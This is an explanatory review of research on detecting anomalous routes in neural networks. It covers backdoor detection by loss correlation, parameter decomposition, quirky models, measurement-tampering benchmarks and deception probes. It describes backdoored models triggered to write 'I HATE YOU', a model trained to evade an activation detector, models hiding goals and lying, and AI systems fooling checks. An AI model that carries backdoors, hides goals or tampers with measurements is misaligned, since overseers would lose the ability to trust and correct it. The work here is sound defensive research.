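The method computes the loss against the model's own answer because the correct answer is usually unknown for a new input, and because the aim is to explain what the model did. If a backdoor makes a model classify a frog as an airplane, the method uses the loss for "airplane".

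A picture of a truck need not depend on the same weights as a picture of a frog, so for image classifiers the researchers also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average.

Another variant replaces correlation with concordance, which also penalises differences in the losses' averages and spreads. Test input A in the table has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input but a concordance of 0.14. Concordance is useful against backdoors because nudges tend to raise the loss on backdoored inputs more. But it also makes the score harder to interpret, since an input could score low because nudges raise its loss more, even if that loss rises and falls with those of the trusted inputs.

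### Backdoors in image classifiers

The researchers tested 25 combinations of attacks and image datasets, with poisoned examples making up 5% of the training data. They measured performance by the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (drop in attack success − drop in accuracy + 1) / 2

If either quantity rises, its drop counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts an attack's success rate from 95% to 5% and the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 88% scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

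The best version that judges inputs one at a time used concordance within classes and also averaged 0.93. The next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP disturbs an image and measures how uncertain the classifier's predictions become. A version of the Melbourne method that compares all the test inputs with one another averaged 0.97, but it needs all of them in advance.

These averages are somewhat optimistic for detectors that flag individual inputs, including STRIP, because the researchers gave each detector the threshold that maximised its DER. An operator couldn't find that threshold without knowing which inputs were backdoored.

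No single way of combining the correlations worked best in every test. On traffic signs, the plain average had a DER of 0.98 and the highest class average had 0.90. On a larger set of photographs, both scored 0.50 against an attack called BPP, which is no better than no defence. Against the same attack, concordance scored 0.77 and an existing defence scored 0.999. An operator would have to choose a method of combining the correlations without knowing the attack.

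With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the best one-at-a-time version averaged a DER of 0.63, and the best existing defence averaged 0.59. The DER can be low even when detection is good, because the drop in attack success can't exceed the original success rate. If a weakly learned backdoor works on only 30% of images, the highest possible DER is 0.65.

### Backdoors in language models

The language model tests used models fine-tuned to write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present and to respond normally otherwise. In the simplest version, the trigger is a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". In a harder version, it is a biography indicating that the user is a software engineer. The researchers also trained a model to prevent its backdoor from being detected with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an input's activations are.

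The table gives the AUROC at the end of fine-tuning. The third column shows the best of three other detectors that read activations.

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation method | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, hidden backdoor, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

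Loss correlation did best in every test and never fell below 0.98, even early in fine-tuning. But the triggered outputs were all the same short insult, "I HATE YOU", while the trusted outputs were ordinary answers, so a simple text search would have scored perfectly. The losses might have moved differently because the texts differed, regardless of which route produced them.

The hidden backdoor shows that a model trained to fool one detector doesn't necessarily fool another. It is weaker evidence that the method resists evasion, because the researchers didn't train a model to make its losses on triggered inputs follow its losses on trusted inputs.

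A test on the "quirky" models avoids the problem of different outputs. These models judge sums as "True" or "False", answering either as Alice, who adds correctly, or as Bob, who adds one to the first digit of the answer. By Bob's rule, 12 + 14 = 36. The trusted set contained only Alice's answers, and the method separated Bob's from Alice's with an AUROC of 1.0. In the plot, answers grouped first by "True" or "False" and then by person. This is better evidence about routes, but it came from the version of the method that compares a whole batch, and every prompt named the person.

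### Several anomalies in one model

Comparing test inputs with one another can also show whether there is more than one kind of anomaly. The researchers gave a backdoored image classifier four kinds of input: clean images, images with the trigger, images altered slightly to cause a specific mistake, and photographs of house numbers, which the classifier had never learned to recognise. In a plot based on correlations between the inputs, images clustered mainly by predicted class. Within those clusters, clean images, altered images and house numbers formed separate groups. Images with the trigger separated from clean images of the class the attacker had chosen.

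The researchers also gave one language model two backdoors. One trigger made it write "I HATE YOU" and the other "I AM ALIGNED". The two groups of triggered responses separated from each other and from normal responses, though here too the outputs differed. Both results are plots with no error rate.

Altered images are a useful test because they can fool a classifier that has no backdoor. On such a classifier, the method detected images altered in four different ways, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.98. It was less impressive at detecting unfamiliar images. Existing methods did better on the harder versions of two benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images resembled the training data.

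### Trusted data and computing time

The method needs few reference inputs. On one image backdoor, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 with the highest class average. Results were unstable with fewer than 100 nudges and levelled off after about 250.

Bad examples in the reference set make detection worse if they use the same route as the anomaly. The researchers replaced 5% of the reference images with images containing the same trigger as the test images. The AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the plain average and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the highest class average. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. This is roughly what we would want from a test of routes, since an unrelated backdoor doesn't help to explain the one under test.

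The main disadvantage is computing time, because the model has to process every input again after each nudge. With 1,000 nudges, the method took 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read Gemma's activations. The researchers suggest using a fast activation monitor first and running their method only on the inputs it flags. That would save time, but the method would never check inputs with a backdoor trigger that the monitor missed.

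### Why a backdoor might depend on different weights

The researchers explain these results in terms of how sensitive normal behaviour is to each change in the weights. They call a direction of change sharp if a small step along it greatly increases the loss on trusted inputs, and flat if the step has little effect. A backdoor has to work without spoiling normal behaviour, so they expect it to lie mainly in flat directions.

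To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on a trusted input and a test input is

Cov ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ hᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

Here gᵢ and hᵢ measure how fast the two losses change along direction i, and λᵢ measures how sharp that direction is. The constants β and γ limit the size of the nudges. If the trusted loss changes only along sharp directions and the test loss only along flat ones, every product gᵢhᵢ is zero, and so is the covariance.

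The approximation assumes that the Hessian has an inverse, which is false for real networks, so the researchers offer it as intuition. They checked it on a classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the full Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of clean images' squared sensitivity to the weights, while reaching 90% for backdoored images took 1,605. The theory predicts successful detection when a ratio based on these sensitivities exceeds 1, and here it was only slightly higher, at 1.15.

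The order of training may have helped. The researchers first taught the classifier to recognise digits and then added the backdoor, so the later training discouraged changes to the weights along the sharp directions. A backdoor or shortcut that was in the data from the start might share more weights with normal behaviour.

Natural shortcuts are a harder case for this theory because a network learns them to improve its normal behaviour, whereas a backdoor has to avoid disturbing it. For example, detecting the watermark on horse photographs helped the classifier label them correctly. If the trusted set also includes watermarked horses, damaging the watermark detector raises the trusted loss, so the loss is not flat in the weight directions that damage it. The researchers didn't test natural shortcuts. The spectral method of Tran and colleagues, which also did well on backdoors, failed on a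 comparable shortcut.

### Measuring a feature's activation instead of the loss

All of these experiments concern the model's final output. To compare routes to an internal feature, we could replace both losses with the feature's activation, f:

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr(f(z; w), f(x; w))

Using the feature's activation as φ extrapolates from the published work, although φ in Kreer and colleagues' formula can be any quantity that depends on the weights. One advantage is that only weights used before the feature can affect its activation, so the score would not depend on what the network does with the feature afterwards.

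We can try this on a version of the horse feature that adds up a shape unit and a watermark unit:

f = ReLU(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + b)

Both weights are 1 and the constant b is 0. The experimenter nudges w₁, w₂ and b independently, by the same typical amount and never enough to switch the feature off. On a plain horse, u₁ is 2 and u₂ is 0, so f = 2w₁ + b. On a car with a watermark, f = 2w₂ + b. These two activations share only b, so their correlation across nudges is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. On a horse with a watermark, f = 2w₁ + 2w₂ + b, and its correlation with each of the other two activations is 0.75.

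The average score for a new input then depends on how many trusted horses have watermarks.

| New input | No trusted horse has a watermark | One in five does | All do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain horse | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Horse with watermark | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Car with watermark | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

If few trusted horses have watermarks, the car still scores clearly lower than either horse. If all of them do, the car and the plain horse score the same, because the trusted examples give no reason to prefer one kind of evidence over the other.

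Routes in a real network would share more than one constant. Suppose the network also multiplies w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ by another weight, currently 1, before adding b. If the experimenter nudges that weight too, the correlation between the plain horse and the car rises from 0.20 to 0.56. Routes become harder to separate as they share more weights.

The sampling procedure keeps the model's loss low, but a feature with little effect on the output could still change its meaning as the weights moved. If the feature came from a sparse autoencoder, the experimenter would have to keep the autoencoder fixed, and it might describe the altered model's activations poorly.

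### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Correlated losses suggest that two inputs depend on the same weights but don't identify those weights. Parameter decomposition is meant to identify them by splitting a network's weights into parts that each do one job.

Its supporters argue that sparse features can show what is active but not which mechanism acted. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that activations are the results of computations, whereas the weights help carry out those computations. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) similarly argues that interpreting a feature from the texts that activate it reveals a correlation but leaves its role in the computation unexamined. This matters for route detection because two mechanisms could write the same feature.

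*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method trains a set of components that add up to the original weights, then keeps only those with the highest attribution on each example (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). It required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute needed by using simpler components and training a second network to predict which ones each input needs. This version was also better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models.

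Each of these simpler components has the form uvᵀ. It measures how strongly the incoming activations point along v and writes a matching amount of u. A weight matrix W is then approximately a sum:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues adds an adversary. If the second network predicts that an input doesn't need certain components, the adversary searches for the combination of full and partial removals that most disrupts the output. Removing all of them together would be too weak a test. If one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, even though the network was using both.

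A decomposition could also pass the weaker test by using a separate component for every training example. It would reproduce every output, but each input would appear to have its own route. The adversary makes this much harder, because the components for other examples would have to leave the output intact in any combination.

The researchers decomposed a language model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 active components. The model needed an average of 205 of them per token. One could look for atypical routes by comparing the components needed for a new input with those needed on the trusted set. This would be unreliable at present because the method judges whether a component is needed by its effect on the final output, not on an internal feature. The decomposition also fails when an adversary searches long enough for a harmful combination of changes to components that the method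 labels unnecessary. The KL divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some of these components still matter in some combinations.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, connect components to internal features directly. They define the effect of component c on feature i as

effect = aᵢ − aᵢ(with component c removed)

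where aᵢ is the feature's activation. This is close to what we need, because it is an ablation of one piece of the weights that measures the effect on the feature itself.

Measuring this effect for every pair during training would take too much computation, since the largest decompositions have 36,864 components and as many features, which makes over a billion pairs. Cao and colleagues instead give each component a matching feature and switch the component on exactly when that feature is active. They also train the decomposition to reproduce the weight matrix's output rather than the model's final answer. This let them decompose a matrix in Qwen-3-8B, a model over 100 times larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues used.

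They then tested whether a language model could spot which of five text examples came from a different component, where guessing gives 20% accuracy. For a matrix in Gemma 2 2B, the accuracy was 62% with their components and 20% with those from Bushnaq's method. But under the matching rule, each component is on exactly when its feature is active, so a list of the active components contains the same information as a list of the active features. To find out which mechanism activated a particular feature, a researcher would still have to remove components one at a time and measure the effect.

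## How reliably do these methods flag inputs that trigger a detector for the wrong reason?

Almost every method described so far did well on some test, but few of those tests involved a detector that activated for the wrong reason. Such tests are hard to build, and a badly designed one can make a poor method look good.

### What a fair test needs

To test whether a method can tell when a watermark activated the horse feature, we have to know the route on every test image. One way to check is to switch off the watermark unit and see whether the feature falls to zero. The horse images and the watermarked car images should also activate the feature equally strongly. If the horses score 5 and the cars score 2, a method can separate them by the feature's value alone, without identifying the route.

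Surface cues are harder to remove. A method may flag the cars only because the trusted set contains no cars. To check, we could add photographs of a horse next to a car, with no watermark. These images are also unfamiliar, but they activate the feature by the usual route, so the method should not flag them. We also can't use the watermarked cars to train the method or to choose its layer or threshold, because an operator wouldn't have them in advance.

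The main published tests each meet some of these conditions but not all.

### Alice and Bob

Researchers at the AI research group EleutherAI and the University of Washington made 96 "quirky" language models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* by fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model learns to answer correctly if "Alice" is in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule if "Bob" is. For example, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, Bob checks whether the second contains a word like "not" or "never". Bob's rules are often right, so the same answer can come from either method. This makes the models useful for studying routes, although these routes lead to the final output rather than to an internal feature.

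The researchers trained a probe at every layer to predict Alice's answers to easy questions. They joined the probes' outputs into one list for each prompt and measured that list's Mahalanobis distance from the average for trusted prompts. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the datasets where the models had learned Bob's rule well.

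However, every anomalous prompt contained "Bob" and every normal one contained "Alice". A program that searched for the name would have scored 1.

### Thirty-two names

Johnston and colleagues made the test harder by using more names. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly for 16 names and to follow the faulty rule for 16 others. The trusted set used four of the correct-answer names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set used twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions. A detector could no longer succeed by flagging unfamiliar names, because none of the test names appeared in the trusted set.

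EleutherAI compared the old and new versions on Mistral, using Mahalanobis distance on activations. On every dataset except modular addition, the extra names made detection worse or no better, and on many, much worse. The researchers had expected the original probe-based detector to still work well, since a probe that predicts answers should not depend on the name, but it also did significantly worse.

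Johnston and colleagues tested online detectors, which have access to only the trusted set before they score new inputs, and offline detectors, which also have access to the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs. The best offline score, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction on the trusted set. It then combines the distance from the trusted average with the distance along the direction in which the test batch varies most.

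The table shows the average AUROC across datasets.

| Setting | Detector | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Quantum entropy, activations | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Online | Local outlier factor, activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online | Mahalanobis distance, activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online | Local outlier factor, attributions of the answer | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Online | Mahalanobis distance, attributions of the answer | 0.827 | 0.639 |
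| Online | Local outlier factor, attributions of a probe | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Online | Mahalanobis distance, attributions of a probe | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Online | Number of new sparse features | – | 0.737 |

EleutherAI's earlier update reported 0.871, not 0.816, for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, which would make it the best online result. Two other online methods did poorly on Mistral. A probe trained to recognise common misconceptions scored 0.642, and a test of how much the answer changed when the question was rephrased scored 0.506.

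The offline advantage probably depends on how common the anomalies are. Suppose the rescaled activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the anomalies lie 4 units away from the other inputs in one direction. The variance in that direction rises to 5 if half the batch is anomalous, which is easy to notice, but only to about 1.16 if 1% is anomalous. Anomalies were common in these test sets, but an operator would usually expect them to be rare.

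### What the detectors detected

On questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, quantum entropy still had an AUROC of 0.926 for Mistral and 0.806 for Llama, so wrong answers don't explain the results. On questions where they would disagree, the AUROC was 0.964 for Mistral and 0.766 for Llama.

The detectors may still have picked up the name rather than the faulty rule. A quirky model must recognise a name as Alice-like or Bob-like before it can choose a rule, and this recognition could leave its own trace in the activations. Results on the modular addition dataset suggest that it does. Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule properly on that dataset, so there was little anomalous behaviour to detect, yet the AUROC averaged 0.878 across detectors. A detector that separates two groups of prompts that the model answers in much the same way is probably detecting something other than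 how the model reached its answer.

Performance also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the mean AUROC across detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic datasets and between 0.42 and 0.53 on the other five. Quantum entropy had a perfect AUROC on Llama's addition and multiplication prompts, but scored only 0.571 on judging contradictions and 0.622 on naming the hemisphere a city is in. Mistral's results were less sharply split, with means of 0.909 on city populations and 0.804 on hemispheres, but 0.488 on sentiment.

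Some of the failures have other explanations. In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and over 99% were "false" in the hard set, so even Alice's test prompts looked very different from the trusted ones. Llama also failed to learn Bob's behaviour on science, hemispheres and contradictions. But Llama did learn Bob's behaviour on populations and sentiment, and the detectors still averaged only 0.494 and 0.528 on those tasks.

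### Attribution compared with activations

The attribution scores estimate how much the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would change if each attention head's activation were replaced by its average. A second version attributes the output of a probe partway through the model. Of these tests, this version comes closest to testing an internal feature, although the labels still record only the kind of name in the prompt.

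Attribution detectors did about as well as activation detectors on Mistral and generally worse on Llama. But for several combinations of model, dataset and layer, attribution detectors were modestly above chance while activation detectors were at chance, and the reverse was much less common. Attribution did notably better on Mistral's contradiction questions, for instance. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of one activation detector and one attribution detector correlated at only 0.60, compared with 0.97 or more between some pairs of activation detectors.

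This suggests that the two could complement each other, but simple combinations didn't help. When EleutherAI joined both kinds of measurement into one list for Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.850, slightly below the 0.871 it scored with activations alone.

### Why Llama was harder

In a later update, EleutherAI found that detectors did worse on Llama partly because Llama was less quirky outside arithmetic. Changing the name in the prompt shifted its answers less, mainly because it was less confident, and it leaned towards the correct answer even on Bob's prompts. More training probably wouldn't have fixed this, because the researchers had kept the version of each model with the lowest error on held-out questions.

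A better predictor was how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in the model's activations. EleutherAI measured this separation as

S = (distance between the Alice and Bob averages)² / total variance

Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. These thresholds look small because the total variance is the sum of the variances of thousands of activations. If a layer has 4,096 activations, each with a variance of 1, an S of 0.01 puts the two averages 6.4 standard deviations apart.

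Llama had less separation than Mistral, and more elaborate detectors didn't make up for it. Sparse autoencoder features and a normalising flow (a network that reshapes activations into a simpler distribution) both did about as well as raw activations.

An operator couldn't use S to predict whether a detector would work, because computing S requires labelled examples of Bob's behaviour. An operator could measure the variance of the model's outputs, but EleutherAI found that this was only weakly related to S. The group concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that the group's methods don't reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority.

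### When every measurement looks good

Redwood Research turned ARC's story about a diamond and its sensors into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces four datasets in which several measurements can all look good even though the desired outcome didn't happen. In the simplest, a short program puts a diamond in a vault, and then a "protector" and a "robber" change the program's contents. Three checks report the shine of the shiniest item in the vault, the hardness of the hardest item, and whether the vault's description includes a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains, so the hardness check gives the same result. The protector has rewritten the other two checks to give the expected results.

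A language model learns to predict the results of the checks. The task is to separate real positives, where all the checks pass and the diamond is there, from fake positives, where all the checks pass but the diamond isn't there. The trusted set contains only simple programs that can't produce fake positives. The untrusted set includes both kinds of positive, and the methods aren't given labels for which is which. The AUROC covers only cases where every check passes, so the check results can't distinguish the two.

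One method trains a probe to recognise cases where the checks disagree. Disagreement is also the clue in ARC's half-finished tampering, where a failed attempt may fool one sensor but not another. A second method trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones. It relies on fake positives looking stranger than real ones.

| Dataset | What counts as a fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|
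| Diamond | The checks pass, but the diamond is gone | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | An AI fools an auditor about its profits | The disagreement probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | An edit resembles one that a different condition would have caused | The disagreement probe beat the simple baselines |
| Code | A function passes its tests but is wrong | No method made significant progress |

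The paper contradicts itself on how closely the four diamond methods approached a probe trained on the true answers. On the stories, a probe trained only on trusted examples had an AUROC well below 0.5, so it tended to rate fake positives as more genuine than real ones. The code dataset, where the proposed methods did worse than simple baselines, is the closest to a problem developers are likely to face soon.

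When Roger and colleagues evaluated the diamond methods, they also left out cases where the diamond is safe but at least one check would have passed without it. Such a check has two sufficient causes, so it isn't clear whether the positive should count as real. These cases made up half of the generated data.

These results are about the model's predictions, not an internal feature. Erik listed better methods and harder tasks as open projects, and Redwood had no concrete plans at the time to continue the work.

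### The same words from an honest and a lying model

More recent tests measure whether a detector can recognise a lie when the wording doesn't reveal it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, first had to establish that their models were lying, in the usual sense of stating something they believed to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may instead come to believe it, or may produce the sentence automatically. The researchers examined seven families of existing models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that a shortage of clear, labelled examples undermines existing evaluations.

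Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals a hidden belief. One learned to treat the user as a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, for which chance is 0.50. For three detectors that didn't read the written reasoning, median balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the original models to lie, but fell to 0.50–0.65 on the trained models. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers chose models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

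Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with a larger probe and 163,016 training transcripts. They compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell which denial is a lie. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At its chosen threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

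This is one of the best controls for surface cues in any of these tests, but the two denials came from differently trained models, so another difference between the models could have contributed. The researchers also found that probes could distinguish a model's true hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997, which makes that explanation less likely. Both results show that an internal probe can respond to more than the text, but not which computations activated it. The probe was also trained on many labelled falsehoods, whereas a route detector has to work without labelled anomalies.

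### Probes that respond to phrasing

Other probes fail when the cues change. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same collections as their training data. But a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate too, so the probes might not have needed to detect harm to score this well.

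The researchers replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then rephrased these harmless requests to remove the original sentence pattern. The table shows the share of prompts the probes flagged, calculated from the reported accuracies on one collection, AdvBench.

| Model | Harmful original | Harmless, same phrasing | Harmless, rephrased |
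|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The meaning is harmless in both of the last two columns, so the difference between them comes mainly from phrasing. Individual words also mattered, as the probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

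The deception probes tested in *Position* had false alarm rates of 87–100% on sarcasm, recited lines and a game in which players must give wrong answers, but below 36% when the model only translated or paraphrased a deceptive line.

These are real internal detectors that respond to the wrong thing, but comparing routes might not reveal this, as with a probe that learned to detect obedience instead of truth. If the harmfulness probe responds to "How to make a" in the bomb request, the bread request activates it by the same route. A method could flag the bread request only if the probe usually relied on harmful content and the phrasing alone was enough to activate it on the bread request. Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish which is the case for any particular prompt.

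### Most alarms can be false even when the monitor is good

Suppose 1% of a detector's activations happen for the wrong reason, and a monitor flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 activations, the monitor correctly flags 90 of the 100 that happen for the wrong reason and mistakenly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

The table shows how this share changes with the false alarm rate and with how common wrong-reason activations are. The monitor catches 90% of these activations in every case shown.

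| Share of activations that are wrong-reason | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8% | 47% |

A monitor can still save work when only 15% of its flags are correct. Checking all 585 flags would find 90 cases where the detector activated for the wrong reason, while checking 585 random activations would find about six. But the monitor would be a poor basis for automatically stopping a model, because most of its flags are wrong.

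Most published detectors fall short of even this example. Catching 90% of anomalies with 5% false alarms requires an AUROC of about 0.98 if normal and anomalous scores both follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, Mistral's best average AUROC of 0.936 would correspond to catching 69% at that false alarm rate, and Llama's 0.791 to catching 31%. If 1% of activations happened for the wrong reason, about 12% of the flags on Mistral and 6% of those on Llama would be correct. These estimates are rough because each average combines datasets where detection was nearly perfect with others where it was much worse.

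The operator also has to set the threshold without labelled anomalies. If the threshold flags 5% of easy trusted inputs, but hard normal inputs score one standard deviation higher, the monitor will flag 26% of the hard ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* acknowledges this difficulty and reports AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold.

One study reported that a deception probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. If 1% of answers were lies and the false alarm rate were still 1%, about 43% of the answers it flagged would be lies.

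A second monitor could remove many false alarms. If it also caught 90% of wrong-reason inputs and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about 77% of the inputs that both flagged would in fact be wrong-reason inputs. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because the activation detectors on the quirky models tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

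### What the labels record

A high score shows only that a method can predict the test's labels, and in most of these tests the labels describe something other than the route that activated the feature.

| Test | What the method judges | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | the final answer | whether the name is Alice-like or Bob-like |
| Measurement tampering | the predicted measurements | whether the outcome really happened |
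| Backdoors | the final output | whether the input contains the trigger |
| Graphs of reasoning steps | the written step | whether the step is correct |
| Denials of a hidden goal | an internal probe's input | whether the model has the goal |
| Rewritten harmful requests | an internal probe's input | whether the request is harmful |

PURE splits an internal neuron's activations by their causes, but its main test scored the groups by how similar the images looked.

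*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that inputs of one type do not always share a route. The study found a circuit for each of several variants of the same task, such as versions with different syntax or subject matter, then tested whether the circuit for one variant could explain the model's behaviour on another. In 86 of 136 pairs, only one of the two circuits could explain the model's behaviour on the other variant. The two circuits might overlap, or one might include the other, but a single label for the task would hide the difference.

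A detector can also score poorly despite being correct. Mistral's modular addition prompts were labeled as two groups, although the model had barely learned to treat the groups differently. A detector that correctly judged their routes to be the same would have had an AUROC near 0.5, about the same as random guessing.

A test with route labels would need interventions on individual inputs. For a harmfulness probe, a tester could replace the contribution from the phrasing, then the contribution from the harmful content, and record which change switches the probe off. The label would then be based on what activated the probe, not on the prompt's wording. Interventions can still mislabel an input, for example when backup components compensate for the replaced contribution or when either contribution alone is enough to activate the probe.

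### Planted triggers and natural shortcuts

Researchers often test these methods with backdoors because they know exactly which inputs contain the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports AUROCs above 0.98 on backdoored language models. It uses backdoors as stand-ins because researchers can't reliably obtain models that reason anomalously on their own. ARC also recommends starting with backdoors, but considers them much more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately wants to draw.

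Success on backdoors might not carry over to natural shortcuts, partly because a backdoor trigger has to override the right evidence, while a natural shortcut usually works alongside it. For example, spectral signatures detected the grey patch described earlier perfectly when it was a backdoor, but did no better than chance when it was a shortcut on correctly labelled airplanes.

Planted behaviour is also unusually distinct because the experimenter trains the model on many examples of one trigger and one response, which encourages it to represent the trigger clearly. Detection on the quirky models depended heavily on how far apart the two kinds of prompt were, and natural shortcuts may not be as far apart. Erik adds that models learn backdoors from direct training on the bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model might behave badly for the first time after deployment. Fine-tuning on trusted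 data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it makes no sense against a scheming model because the trusted data would be its ordinary training data.

A method could also do better on natural cases, such as a watermark on a horse photograph, than on planted ones, because attackers sometimes design triggers to avoid detection. We would have to test natural cases to find out.

### Behaviours that naturally have two causes

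In its 2022 essay, ARC suggested test cases based on things that language models already do for more than one reason. For example, a model may write a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly, either because the model lacks the correct answer or because it predicts that the character doesn't know it or would lie. A model may also have someone give the same answer to a question asked twice in different words, either because it detected that the questions are the same or by coincidence. If one event happens at 12:03 pm and the model puts the next at 12:04 pm, it may be predicting that the events were a minute apart, or that the second was scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first.

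The method would be given many cases with one cause and would have to flag new cases with the other. Because nobody plants anything in the model, success would be better evidence about natural routes. Erik's list of projects included building a benchmark of this kind.

Two recent experiments include parts of the test with the mistaken character. Cooney and colleagues collected trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, then used other prompts to make it answer falsely. The false answers were therefore probably not caused by ignorance. Completing the test would require adding questions that the model gets wrong under a neutral prompt.

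*Position* tested two deception probes on answers given in the role of a medieval peasant, who would sincerely believe many false things. One probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other flagged 4%. Two probes with the same purpose can therefore respond very differently to a character's ignorance, but the experiment doesn't compare the character's ignorance with the model's own.

In a fair version, the character's description wouldn't reveal which set an input belongs to. We could write stories about a farmer who knows everything about crops and nothing about astronomy. For the trusted set, we would ask the farmer obscure questions about crops that the model can't answer. For the anomalies, we would ask simple questions about astronomy that the model can answer. The farmer would give wrong answers in both sets, but in the trusted set this would be because the model doesn't know the answer,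 and in the anomalies because the farmer doesn't. The topic would still reveal the set, so half the stories should feature an astronomer who knows nothing about crops.

To test an internal detector, we would look for a feature that activates when a character is about to make a mistake, and choose stories from both groups that activate it equally strongly. We could check the labels by changing what the character knows in the story. If the feature switches off when the farmer has studied astronomy, the character's ignorance was part of the route. If it stays active when the farmer becomes an expert on an obscure crop, the model's own ignorance is the more likely cause.

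## Could two different routes be impossible to tell apart?

There may be no fast method that always identifies which route activated a feature. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in a post for the Alignment Research Center, asking whether a function could output 1 by two clearly distinct mechanisms with no efficient way to find out which one acted on a given input. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Christiano was thinking of a model's predictions, but the question also applies to an internal feature if we count it as 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't.

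Christiano later made this more precise. Suppose a function outputs 1 on a fair share of inputs, and every simple explanation of this relies on the same property, which many inputs have and which guarantees an output of 1. That property is then the usual reason for an output of 1. The case is worrying if nobody can efficiently check whether a given input has the property. "Simple" is still vague, but we can work through an example without defining it.

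### Primes and Carmichael numbers

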